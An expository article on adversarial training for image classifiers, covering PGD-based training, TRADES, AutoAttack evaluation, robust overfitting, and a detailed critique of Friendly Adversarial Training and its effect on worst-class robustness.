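# Adversarial training with a separate attack strength for each example, and what it does to the least protected class

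## Adversarial training and the case for varying attack strength

Adversarial training (AT) makes a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, harder to fool. An attack alters each training image slightly, in whatever direction most raises the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered image. The standard method attacks every image with the same strength. Around 2018, researchers began proposing variants that set the strength separately for each image, arguing that some images can bear a stronger attack than others. Papers on several of these variants claimed better accuracy on ordinary images with little or no loss of robustness. It remains unsettled how much of that robustness survives tougher testing and how the variants affect the classes of image that a model protects worst.

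### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one but that a model misclassifies. A model can classify an input correctly and then misclassify it after a change too small for a person to notice. Most work on images limits how much each colour value can change. These values run from 0 to 255, and the radius, written ε, is the most the attacker may change any of them. For small colour images, the radius is usually 8/255, or eight steps on that scale. The images within the radius of an image x form a small cube around it, B(x, ε).

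The researcher chooses the radius. The margin is the distance from an image to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, so it depends on both the image and the model and changes as the model learns. An attack on a correctly classified image can succeed only if the radius is at least as large as the margin.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work starts from:

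$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the altered image x′ within the radius that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on those altered images. If the loss stays low even at the worst point of the cube, no alteration within the radius can make the model misclassify that image.

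Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^{t}} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The step moves every value by the step size α in that direction, and the projection Π returns any value that is now outside the radius to its edge. For example, an "image" might have three original values, 120, 60 and 200, with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. If the altered image after some steps is 127, 57 and 200, and the signs of the gradient are plus, minus and plus, the next step gives 129, 55 and 202. The first value is now 9 away from its original, so the projection returns it to 128. The other two are within the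 radius and stay the same, so the new image is 128, 55 and 202. PGD-10 uses ten such steps.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), covers the whole radius in a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at a large radius resisted FGSM but had no robustness against PGD. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

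### What standard AT buys, and what it costs

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton describe in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each class has exactly 1,000 test images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, robust accuracy should count only images for which the model labels every point in the cube correctly. An attack searches the cube without checking every point, so the measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack can lower. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the attack and the radius.

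Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 8/255 and seven steps of size 2/255. It reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training, and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20. These settings have changed little since. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses a radius of 8/255 and ten steps of size 2/255, and describes its settings as common.

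The loss of clean accuracy prompted the best-known alternative to standard AT. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts: the images it gets wrong anyway, and those it gets right but which lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

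The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second, weighted by β, penalises any change in the model's predicted probabilities under attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.53% to 44.68% to 50.64%. β therefore adjusts the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but, like the radius, is the same for every image.

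### Two reasons to distrust a reported figure

PGD proved less reliable than it had seemed. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced its failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when a model is extremely confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. They demonstrated the vanishing gradient on one published CIFAR-10 model by dividing its output scores by a constant, which restored the gradient without changing any classification. PGD then measured the model's robustness much more accurately.

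Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

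Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models without a random component had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported, and 13 were lower by more than 10 points. The Mądry model fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%, and one other defence from 66.9% to 26.93%. A drop of about three points was thus ordinary for sound adversarial training, so a lead of two or three points measured by PGD alone is weak evidence that one method beats another.

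Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test. The public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models and also invites attacks designed against particular models. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on tiny images carry over poorly to larger ones. This is a fair objection to treating a CIFAR-10 score as a measure of real-world security, but it matters less when comparing two training methods under the same attack.

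The other reason for caution is that robust accuracy can fall when adversarial training runs too long, whereas long training rarely hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and found that robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% soon after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. It also occurred with TRADES, where robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% in their reproduction, and gentler learning-rate schedules did not eliminate it.

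Plain PGD training, stopped at its peak, matched the published result of TRADES. Papers therefore report both the best checkpoint, which scores highest by some stated rule during training, and the last. A new method that improves only the last checkpoint may just slow the overfitting, which early stopping does without a new method. Scores for the best checkpoint can also mislead, since Rice and colleagues chose theirs in this comparison by its score on the test set, which somewhat inflates any method's result.

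### The argument against one radius for all

The first argument for varying the attack strength is geometric. In *CAT*, a paper on customized adversarial training, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) built an artificial data set of two classes that a straight line can separate, with a true margin of 1.75 on each side. Ordinary training found the right line. Adversarial training came close to it at radius 1 but produced a badly distorted boundary at radius 4.

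A one-dimensional version of the example shows why. Put the nearest members of the two classes at −1.75 and +1.75, with the correct boundary at 0. An attack of radius 1 can move them to −0.75 and +0.75, which leaves each on its own side. An attack of radius 4 can move the left-hand point to +2.25, beyond the nearest member of the other class, where training still labels it "left" although the correct label there is "right". No boundary can fit both labels, so the model gets some of the points wrong. A point at −10 stays far from the boundary under either attack and could take a much larger radius without conflict, so no single radius suits every point. Cheng and colleagues concluded that images close to the boundary should get a smaller radius, and suggested that the familiar loss of clean accuracy may come from using too large a radius on them.

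Experiments on real images give the argument some support. In *SORA* (2026), a study of low-compute adversarial training with single-step attacks, the proposed method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.85% at a training radius of 4/255 to 79.90% at 8/255 and 67.66% at 16/255. Mądry and colleagues had already found that small networks trained with PGD could end up predicting one class for every input, although the same networks learned well from unaltered images.

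But the linear example proves less about CIFAR-10 than it seems to. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between images by the largest difference in any colour value, which is also how the attack radius is measured. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart. Cubes of radius 0.031, roughly 8/255, can meet only if their centres are within 0.062 of each other, so cubes around images of different classes never overlap, and a classifier that is both accurate and fully robust exists for these images. Zhang and colleagues showed a true conflict in an artificial case: a line cut into stretches of width ε with alternating labels. There, a perfectly accurate classifier fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer fails on only half.

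An experiment in *CAT* points the same way. Cheng and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and tested each version at 0.01. As the training radius grew, robust accuracy fell from 69.79% to 69.06% to 66.04% on test images but stayed above 99% on training images. The network could still fit the training images at the larger radii, but it generalized less well to new ones.

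A weaker claim is probably still true, that at a given radius some images are too hard for a particular network to learn from the available data. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) suggests one reason. Even where classes are well separated, an image can lie nearer to an image of another class than to those of its own, so a good boundary can exist and still be hard to find. On this reading, whether an image is "too close" depends on the model and the stage of training, and a method has to estimate it during training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed one such method, Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. FAT estimates this by stopping each attack soon after it succeeds. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the idea, replacing the fixed 8/255 with a radius for each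 image that depends on how confident the model is about it relative to other images.

In all such schemes, the test still attacks every image at 8/255, including those that training attacked at 3/255. Weakening the attack on a difficult image is therefore worthwhile only if the model would have misclassified that image under the test attack anyway, or if doing so improves its handling of other images. If difficult images are concentrated in a few classes, a rule that sets the strength from each image alone may train whole classes against weaker attacks.

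### Worst-class robust accuracy and robust fairness

An average over ten classes cannot show such an effect. The invented figures below give the robust accuracy, in per cent, of two models under the same attack.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 56 | 62 | 42 | 40 | 43 | 44 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 50 | 40 |
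| Model B | 62 | 74 | 36 | 18 | 30 | 38 | 54 | 60 | 64 | 64 | 50 | 18 |

A leaderboard would rank the two models equally, but an attacker who can choose the target would much prefer to face model B, whose robust accuracy on the fourth class is below one in five. Worst-class robust accuracy, shown in the last column, is the lowest robust accuracy of any class. Robust fairness is the evenness of robust accuracy across classes, and does not refer to fairness between groups of people. *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on adjusting adversarial training class by class, gives the stop sign as an example of a class whose weakness would matter to a self-driving car, however good the average. A hard class is one with low accuracy relative to the others, such as cat in CIFAR-10.

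*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes the common aim of methods in this area as improving fairness between classes without giving up much robustness overall. Overall robustness matters because a model that fails on every example treats all classes equally. The gaps between classes are large. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and colleagues with first reporting, in 2021, differences of more than 30 points.

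The choice of checkpoint affects the worst class far more than the average. In one run of standard AT on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues recorded the highest overall robust accuracy, 53.2%, at epoch 108, when the worst class was at 23.5%. Two epochs later, overall accuracy was 52.6% and the worst class had risen to 28.1%. The usual rule of keeping the checkpoint with the highest overall robust accuracy would select the first model, which is 0.6 points higher on average but 4.6 points lower on the worst class, a difference of 46 of that class's 1,000 test images. Between many neighbouring epochs in that stretch of training, the worst class moved by nearly 10 points while the average changed by less than one, so a worst-class figure from a single checkpoint is an unreliable basis for comparing methods.

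## Friendly Adversarial Training: stopping the attack soon after it succeeds

FAT sets the attack strength for each image while the attack is running. It takes PGD steps until the model misclassifies the altered image, takes at most a few more, and trains on the result. An image that the model misclassifies after one small step enters training almost unaltered, while one that it never misclassifies goes through the whole attack, as in standard AT. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition on adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues named it FAT in 2020 and gave it a formal objective and a theoretical bound.

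### The least harmful input that still fools the model

Standard AT looks for the input in the cube B(x, ε) with the highest loss. An attacker does not need that particular input, because any misclassified one will do. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between attack and defence, and they change what the inner search looks for:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_{k} L(\theta, x', k) \ge \rho$$

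Here k runs over all the classes, so the subtracted term is the loss the input would have if its label were the class the model predicts. The condition holds only when the model predicts a wrong class and the loss for the true class exceeds the loss for the predicted class by at least ρ, a small positive constant. Among the inputs that meet the condition, FAT takes the one with the lowest loss. The outer minimisation is the same as in standard AT.

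The table below gives invented figures for three inputs in the cube around a picture of a cat. The loss is cross-entropy, which here is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to "cat". The last column is the left-hand side of the condition.

| Input | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Loss | Lead of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.86 | none |
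| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.93 | 4.32 | 4.22 |

Standard AT would train on C. When ρ is 0.2, FAT trains on B, the mildest input that the model gets wrong with enough confidence. When ρ is 0.5, B no longer qualifies, so FAT trains on C, as standard AT would. A never qualifies, because the model still classifies it as a cat. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues give a second version of the objective that measures the lead in probability instead of loss, which would make B's lead 0.10.

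When the model classifies every input in the cube correctly, no input meets the condition, and FAT uses the one with the highest loss, as standard AT does. If the loss at the chosen input is close to zero, the model classifies that input correctly. The search therefore found no misclassified input, and the chosen input has the highest loss in the cube. So in their ideal forms, FAT and standard AT define a perfectly robust classifier in the same way. Every real network has many images that it cannot yet protect, and the two methods treat those images differently.

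### PGD-K-τ, line by line

A search of the whole cube for the mildest misclassified input is as impractical as a search for the worst one. Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a small change to PGD. Their algorithm, PGD-K-τ, takes at most K steps and allows τ extra steps once the model has begun to misclassify the image:

```
1  x' ← x
2  while K > 0:
3      if the model misclassifies x' and τ = 0: stop
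4      else if the model misclassifies x': τ ← τ − 1
5      x' ← Π( x' + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x') )
6      K ← K − 1
7  return x'
```

Line 1 starts from the unaltered image, and line 2 limits the attack to K steps. Line 3 ends the attack if the prediction is wrong and no extra steps remain. If the prediction is wrong but extra steps remain, line 4 uses one. Line 5 takes the ordinary PGD step, and line 6 counts it.

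Suppose that K = 10 and τ = 1, and that the fourth attack step on a picture of a cat changes the model's prediction to "dog".

| Steps taken so far | Prediction | τ before the check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | cat | 1 | take another step |
| 4 | dog | 1 | lower τ to 0, take another step |
| 5 | dog | 0 | stop |

The model trains on the image produced by the fifth step, which keeps the label "cat". If the fifth step had changed the prediction back to "cat", the attack would have continued until the next wrong prediction or the tenth step, whichever came first.

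If the model classifies another picture of a cat as a dog before any attack, and τ is 0, line 3 stops the algorithm before its first step, so the model trains on the unaltered picture. The picture would get one step with τ = 1 and all ten in standard AT. Stopping early makes some sense, because a model cannot classify an image robustly before it classifies it correctly. But the images that the model handles worst also get the least training against attack, and a hard class contains more of them than other classes do.

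When τ equals K, the attack always runs all K steps, as in ordinary PGD. Standard AT is therefore a special case of FAT.

The algorithm only loosely follows the objective. PGD moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and the mildest misclassified input in the cube may lie elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size α as an approximation to ρ, but τα is a distance in colour values and ρ is a difference in loss. One extra step may barely change the loss on one picture but multiply it on another.

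The step size also determines how much FAT weakens the attack. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues mostly used steps of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Four steps can change a colour value by at most 7.1, and the fifth can reach the limit of 8. The cat that flipped at the fourth step may therefore have reached the edge of the cube by the time the attack stopped. FAT skipped only the later steps, which could still have raised the loss by moving the image around inside the cube. Measured by distance, FAT mainly weakens the attack on images that flip within about the first three steps.

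### Cross-over mixture

Zhang and colleagues argue for weakening those attacks because of a problem they call cross-over mixture, which they illustrate with a drawing of two classes of points and the boundary between them. In the drawing, steps six to ten of a ten-step attack carry many points well past the boundary and in among the unaltered points of the other class. An attack of radius 4 caused the same conflict in the linear example. Stopping early leaves the altered points just across the boundary, where training on them can still move it but they don't land among the other class.

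On CIFAR-10, cubes of radius 8/255 around images of different classes never overlap, so the altered images cannot mix in this way in pixel space. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for mixing in the outputs of the network's intermediate layers. They trained an eight-layer network on unaltered images of birds and deer, attacked the images with PGD-20, and plotted the seventh layer's outputs after reducing them to two dimensions. The two classes formed separate clouds for unaltered images, heavily mixed clouds after the full attack, and largely separate clouds when the attack stopped at the first misclassification. A larger network trained on all ten classes gave similar plots for deer, horses and trucks.

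These plots are weaker evidence than they look. Both networks had trained only on unaltered images before the attack, and such networks have almost no robustness, so the full attack pushes nearly every image to a confident wrong prediction. If a network confidently classifies an attacked image of a bird as a deer, its last few layers must represent that image much as they represent a deer. The mixed clouds therefore mostly show that the attack worked. Plots from a network well into adversarial training would test the claim more directly, as would a measurement of the mixing.

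An experiment with larger training radii supports the argument better. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, at radii from 0.03 to 0.15 (roughly 8/255 to 38/255) and tested it at 8/255. As the training radius grew, the robust accuracy of standard AT under PGD rose slightly, then dropped sharply beyond about 15/255. FAT kept its robust accuracy at larger radii, and its lead in clean accuracy widened. On SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, standard AT failed beyond about 8/255, while FAT kept working at larger radii. FAT with τ = 3 also declined on CIFAR-10 once the radius passed about 23/255, which fits the argument because three extra steps at a large radius carry an image far beyond the boundary.

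In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues also tested with the C&W attack, which in their version is PGD with a different loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. Beyond a training radius of about 19/255, both FAT and standard AT did poorly against it, even where accuracy under ordinary PGD was still rising. Their explanation is that the two losses push an attack in different directions, so a network trained on PGD images learns to resist PGD images in particular. If they are right, part of the robustness FAT gains from a larger training radius is specific to one kind of attack.

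### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues support FAT with a bound on adversarial risk, the probability that the cube around a randomly drawn example contains at least one misclassified input. Their Theorem 1 holds for any classifier f, any distribution of examples and any loss L that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L^{*}(f(X'), Y)\big]$$

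$$L^{*} = \begin{cases} \min L(f(X'), Y) + \rho & \text{if } f(X') \ne Y \\ \max L(f(X'), Y) & \text{if } f(X') = Y \end{cases}$$

X is the unaltered example, Y is its label and X′ is an input in its cube. Like TRADES, the proof divides errors into examples that the classifier gets wrong without any attack and examples that it gets right but an attack can flip. The first kind has a loss of at least 1 when unaltered, so the first expectation covers it. The second kind has at least one misclassified input in its cube. The loss is at least 1 at every misclassified input, so the second expectation covers this kind even though it uses the lowest loss among those inputs rather than the highest.

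The usual bound uses the highest loss in the cube for every example, whatever the model predicts there. FAT's bound is tighter as long as ρ is small. Suppose the model classifies the cat in the earlier table correctly before the attack. The cat still counts as one error, because an attack can change the model's prediction. Its contribution to the second term is 4.32 (the loss at C) in the usual bound and 1.52 (the loss at B plus a ρ of 0.2) in FAT's.

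A tighter bound on every classifier's error does not show that training with it will find a classifier with lower error. The larger loss that standard AT assigns to the cat image might make the model protect that image more firmly, or it might distort the boundary for other images, and only experiments can show which effect is larger. The theorem also concerns the whole distribution of examples, so it does not address robust overfitting. The algorithm differs from the theorem because PGD-K-τ only approximates the minimum and maximum, and because the basic version of FAT trains only on altered images, with no separate loss term for unaltered ones.

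### An automatic curriculum

FAT resembles curriculum learning, in which a model learns from easy examples first and harder ones later, but it has no preset schedule. As the model's margins grow, PGD needs more steps to reach a misclassified input, so the same stopping rule produces stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues counted the attack steps per image during 100 epochs of training with K = 10. Standard AT always took ten steps. FAT took fewer, and its average rose during training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate.

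In the earlier *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained on attacks of widely varying strength. Zhang and colleagues point out that with this method someone has to decide when to add PGD steps. They raise the same objection to dynamic adversarial training, a 2019 method that grades attacks by how close they are to converging. But their own best results also relied on a planned schedule. For their main comparison with standard AT, they started with τ = 0 and raised it by one at epochs 50 and 90, and they used other schedules for the TRADES and MART versions.

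*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 survey, classes FAT as a curriculum method and suggests that such methods may work because weak attacks early in training help a model generalize. There is little evidence for that explanation at the usual radius. Pang and colleagues tried a simple curriculum, raising the radius from zero to 8/255 for all images over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was between 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% without the gradual start, and clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. *Ignition Phase* (2025) likewise reports that, in preliminary tests under standardized evaluation, curriculum adversarial training gave more mixed results than its reputation as broadly superior to standard AT would suggest. If FAT changes the results much more than a gradual start does, the main cause is probably that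 it treats individual images differently and continues to do so until the end of training.

A curriculum matters more when the full attack is too strong for training to begin at all. The clearest evidence comes from a method that closely resembles FAT and that Zhang and colleagues credit as independent work: Adversarial Training with Early Stopping (ATES), which Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*. ATES also stops PGD early and makes the attacks harder as training proceeds. In the final version of the paper, from 2021, the method has become P-SAT and has an explicit confidence limit, λ. For two classes, its inner problem is:

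$$\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \min\Big\{ L(\theta, x', y),\ -\log\tfrac{1-\lambda}{2} \Big\}$$

The second quantity in the braces caps the loss. With λ = 0, the cap is the loss at which the correct class has a probability of one half, so the attack ends as soon as the prediction flips. With λ = 0.5, the attack may continue until the probability of the correct class falls to one quarter. With λ = 1, there is no cap, and the attack is full PGD. P-SAT raises λ from 0 to 1 during training, so it finishes as standard AT, whereas FAT still stops attacks early in the last epoch. P-SAT also measures the model's confidence directly, while FAT counts steps, so the λ in P-SAT plays nearly the same role as ρ in the probability version of FAT's objective.

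Sitawarin and colleagues tested P-SAT on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard AT got stuck at 11.22% accuracy with or without an attack, because the network gave the same output for every digit. Changing the optimizer, the learning rate or the random seed did not fix this at any radius of 0.35 or more. P-SAT reached 97.87% clean accuracy and 58.50% under AutoAttack. The attack in standard AT "killed" training, to use the word from the FAT paper's title, and early stopping prevented this.

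The effect at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was much smaller. With a large network, P-SAT raised clean accuracy from 86.18% to 86.84% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.72% to 50.75%. With a small network, clean accuracy rose by 3.3 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.7. At 24/255, the small network gained 10.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.0 points of robust accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that PGD seldom stops early at a small radius, so P-SAT behaves much like standard AT. FAT is more likely to differ from standard AT at a small radius, since it never returns to the full attack for images whose prediction flips.

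### Computation and the choice of τ

Stopping early also reduces the computation needed for training. Each PGD step needs a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, and updating the parameters needs one more. Standard AT with K = 10 therefore uses eleven backward passes per image, while FAT uses six if it averages five attack steps. This reduction shrinks as the number of steps rises during training. It also requires a program that removes finished images from the batch and stops computing gradients for them.

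A larger τ requires more computation and also affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network and ResNet-18 with every value of τ from 0 to 10, five times each, at a radius of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell as τ increased. Robust accuracy rose until τ reached about 2, then levelled off, whether the attack was FGSM, C&W, or PGD with 10, 20 or 100 steps. They concluded that it is enough to choose τ from 0, 1, 2 and 3.

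The levelling-off is partly due to the step size Zhang and colleagues used, which lets an image reach the edge of the cube in five steps. An image that flips at the third step is therefore already there with τ = 2, and a larger τ can change it only within the cube. With a smaller step size, the same τ would stop the attack nearer to the decision boundary, and a different value might be best. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the step size and K, and they call the best choice of τ an open question. Like β in TRADES, τ trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but it affects only images that an attack can flip.

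### Versions for TRADES and MART

The attack in TRADES increases the KL divergence without using the correct label. FAT for TRADES increases the same divergence but stops by the same rule as before, once the model's prediction differs from the correct label and the τ extra steps have been used. It starts from the image plus a little random noise because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the image itself, so the gradient there is also zero and gives PGD no direction to move in.

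The stopping rule has a stronger effect when FAT is combined with TRADES than in plain FAT. If the model misclassifies an image from the outset and τ is 0, the attack never moves beyond the initial noise. The predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked images are then almost identical, so the penalty for differences between them nearly disappears and only the ordinary loss remains. TRADES without early stopping would still train the model to give steady predictions around that image, even though they are wrong. FAT's version seems more sensible on this point, though the image gets no protection until the model learns to classify it correctly.

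The paper's formula for FAT for TRADES computes the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, as TRADES does, but its printed algorithm computes it on the altered image. The difference matters because training on altered images usually lowers clean accuracy.

The other version builds on MART, or Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training, which gives extra weight to images that the model handles badly. MART adds a KL penalty to the loss on the attacked image and multiplies that penalty by one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label on the unaltered image. FAT for MART keeps this loss but replaces full PGD with PGD-K-τ. When τ = 0, PGD-K-τ does not alter images that the model already misclassifies. The altered and unaltered inputs are then identical, so the KL penalty is zero and MART's extra weight has no effect. Zhang and colleagues raised τ at epochs 20, 40, 60 and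 80, so this conflict affected only the first part of training.

### The results of 2020

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on Wide ResNets, a family of large image networks whose names give the number of layers and a width factor. The table below shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with all attacks at a radius of about 8/255. Attack details such as step size differ between the three groups, so only rows in the same group are comparable.

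| Network | Method | Training radius | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-32-10 | Standard AT | 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| WRN-32-10 | FAT | 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| WRN-32-10 | FAT | 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| WRN-34-10 | FAT for TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| WRN-34-10 | FAT for TRADES, β = 6 | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |
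| WRN-34-10 | MART, β = 6 | 8/255 | 83.62 | 58.24 | 53.67 |
| WRN-34-10 | FAT for MART, β = 6 | 8/255 | 86.40 | 57.89 | 52.28 |
| WRN-34-10 | FAT for MART, β = 6 | 16/255 | 84.39 | 59.13 | 52.85 |

On WRN-32-10, FAT at 8/255 has two points more clean accuracy than standard AT and about the same robust accuracy. At 16/255 it has about the same clean accuracy and four points more robust accuracy under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues concluded from such results that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy. That conclusion goes too far, because Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% after ordinary training, about six points above FAT's best clean accuracy in the table.

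The baseline is a bigger problem, because Zhang and colleagues copied the table's standard AT figures from the paper on dynamic adversarial training instead of training the model themselves. The clean and PGD-20 figures match those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. Yang, Kong and Kim later trained standard AT themselves on the nearly identical WRN-34-10 for *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2023). Their model reached 87.02% clean accuracy and 57.50% under PGD-20. The PGD-20 result is almost 12 points above the copied figure and well above both FAT results on WRN-32-10.

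That comparison is not like for like either. Zhang and colleagues reported FAT's results at the last checkpoint, where robust overfitting does the most damage. Training settings also matter. Pang and colleagues found that switching between two common sets of settings could change robust accuracy by about five points, and that a slightly different weight decay (the strength of a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small) could change it by more than seven. They also found that papers in this field seldom agree on such settings. The WRN-32-10 figures therefore cannot show whether FAT is better than well-trained standard AT.

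The comparison with TRADES is more informative because TRADES was a strong baseline. Zhang and colleagues copied the TRADES figures too, but they retested the released TRADES model with randomly started attacks and got a similar ranking. At 8/255, FAT for TRADES gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.6 points under PGD-20. At 16/255, it lost 0.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.5 points under PGD-20. It didn't beat TRADES on both measures at either setting, so early stopping moved the model along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

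FAT may still lose less robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy gained than lowering β does. In the copied results, TRADES with β = 1 has 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD-20, so lowering β from 6 to 1 loses about two robust points for each clean point gained. FAT at 8/255 lost less than half a point. But the first reductions in β usually lose the least robust accuracy per clean point. In the small-network results from the TRADES paper, lowering β from 5 to 1 lost 1.1 robust points per clean point, and lowering it from 1 to 0.1 lost 4.2. The fair comparison would be with TRADES at a β of perhaps 3 or 4, but Zhang and colleagues tabulate only 1 and 6. At β = 1, FAT for TRADES scored higher than TRADES on both measures, by 1.3 clean points and 0.6 robust points, though the robust gain is smaller than the standard deviation between its runs.

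Whether FAT for MART looks more robust than MART can depend on the attack used to test them. At 16/255, FAT for MART is 0.9 points ahead under PGD-20 but 0.8 points behind under C&W. At 8/255, it trails by 0.4 points under PGD-20 and by 1.4 under C&W. Both results suggest that PGD-20 overstates the robustness of models trained with early-stopped PGD. When Pang and colleagues added FAT's stopping rule to their baseline, accuracy under PGD-10 hardly changed, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about two points.

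### Later uses of early stopping

Researchers continued to use FAT as a representative of adversarial training because of its high clean accuracy. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) chose it for its balance of clean and robust accuracy, but their two FAT models had only 52% and 25% robust accuracy under a stronger version of PGD.

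*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) also stops PGD early, but to save computation when testing a model. PGD with a fixed step size can return to an input it has already visited, and without randomness it will then repeat the same loop until its steps run out. The proposed method detects the loop and either ends the attack or uses the remaining steps to start again from a new random point. Continuing the loop would only revisit the same inputs, whereas FAT deliberately stops while PGD could still find inputs with a higher loss.

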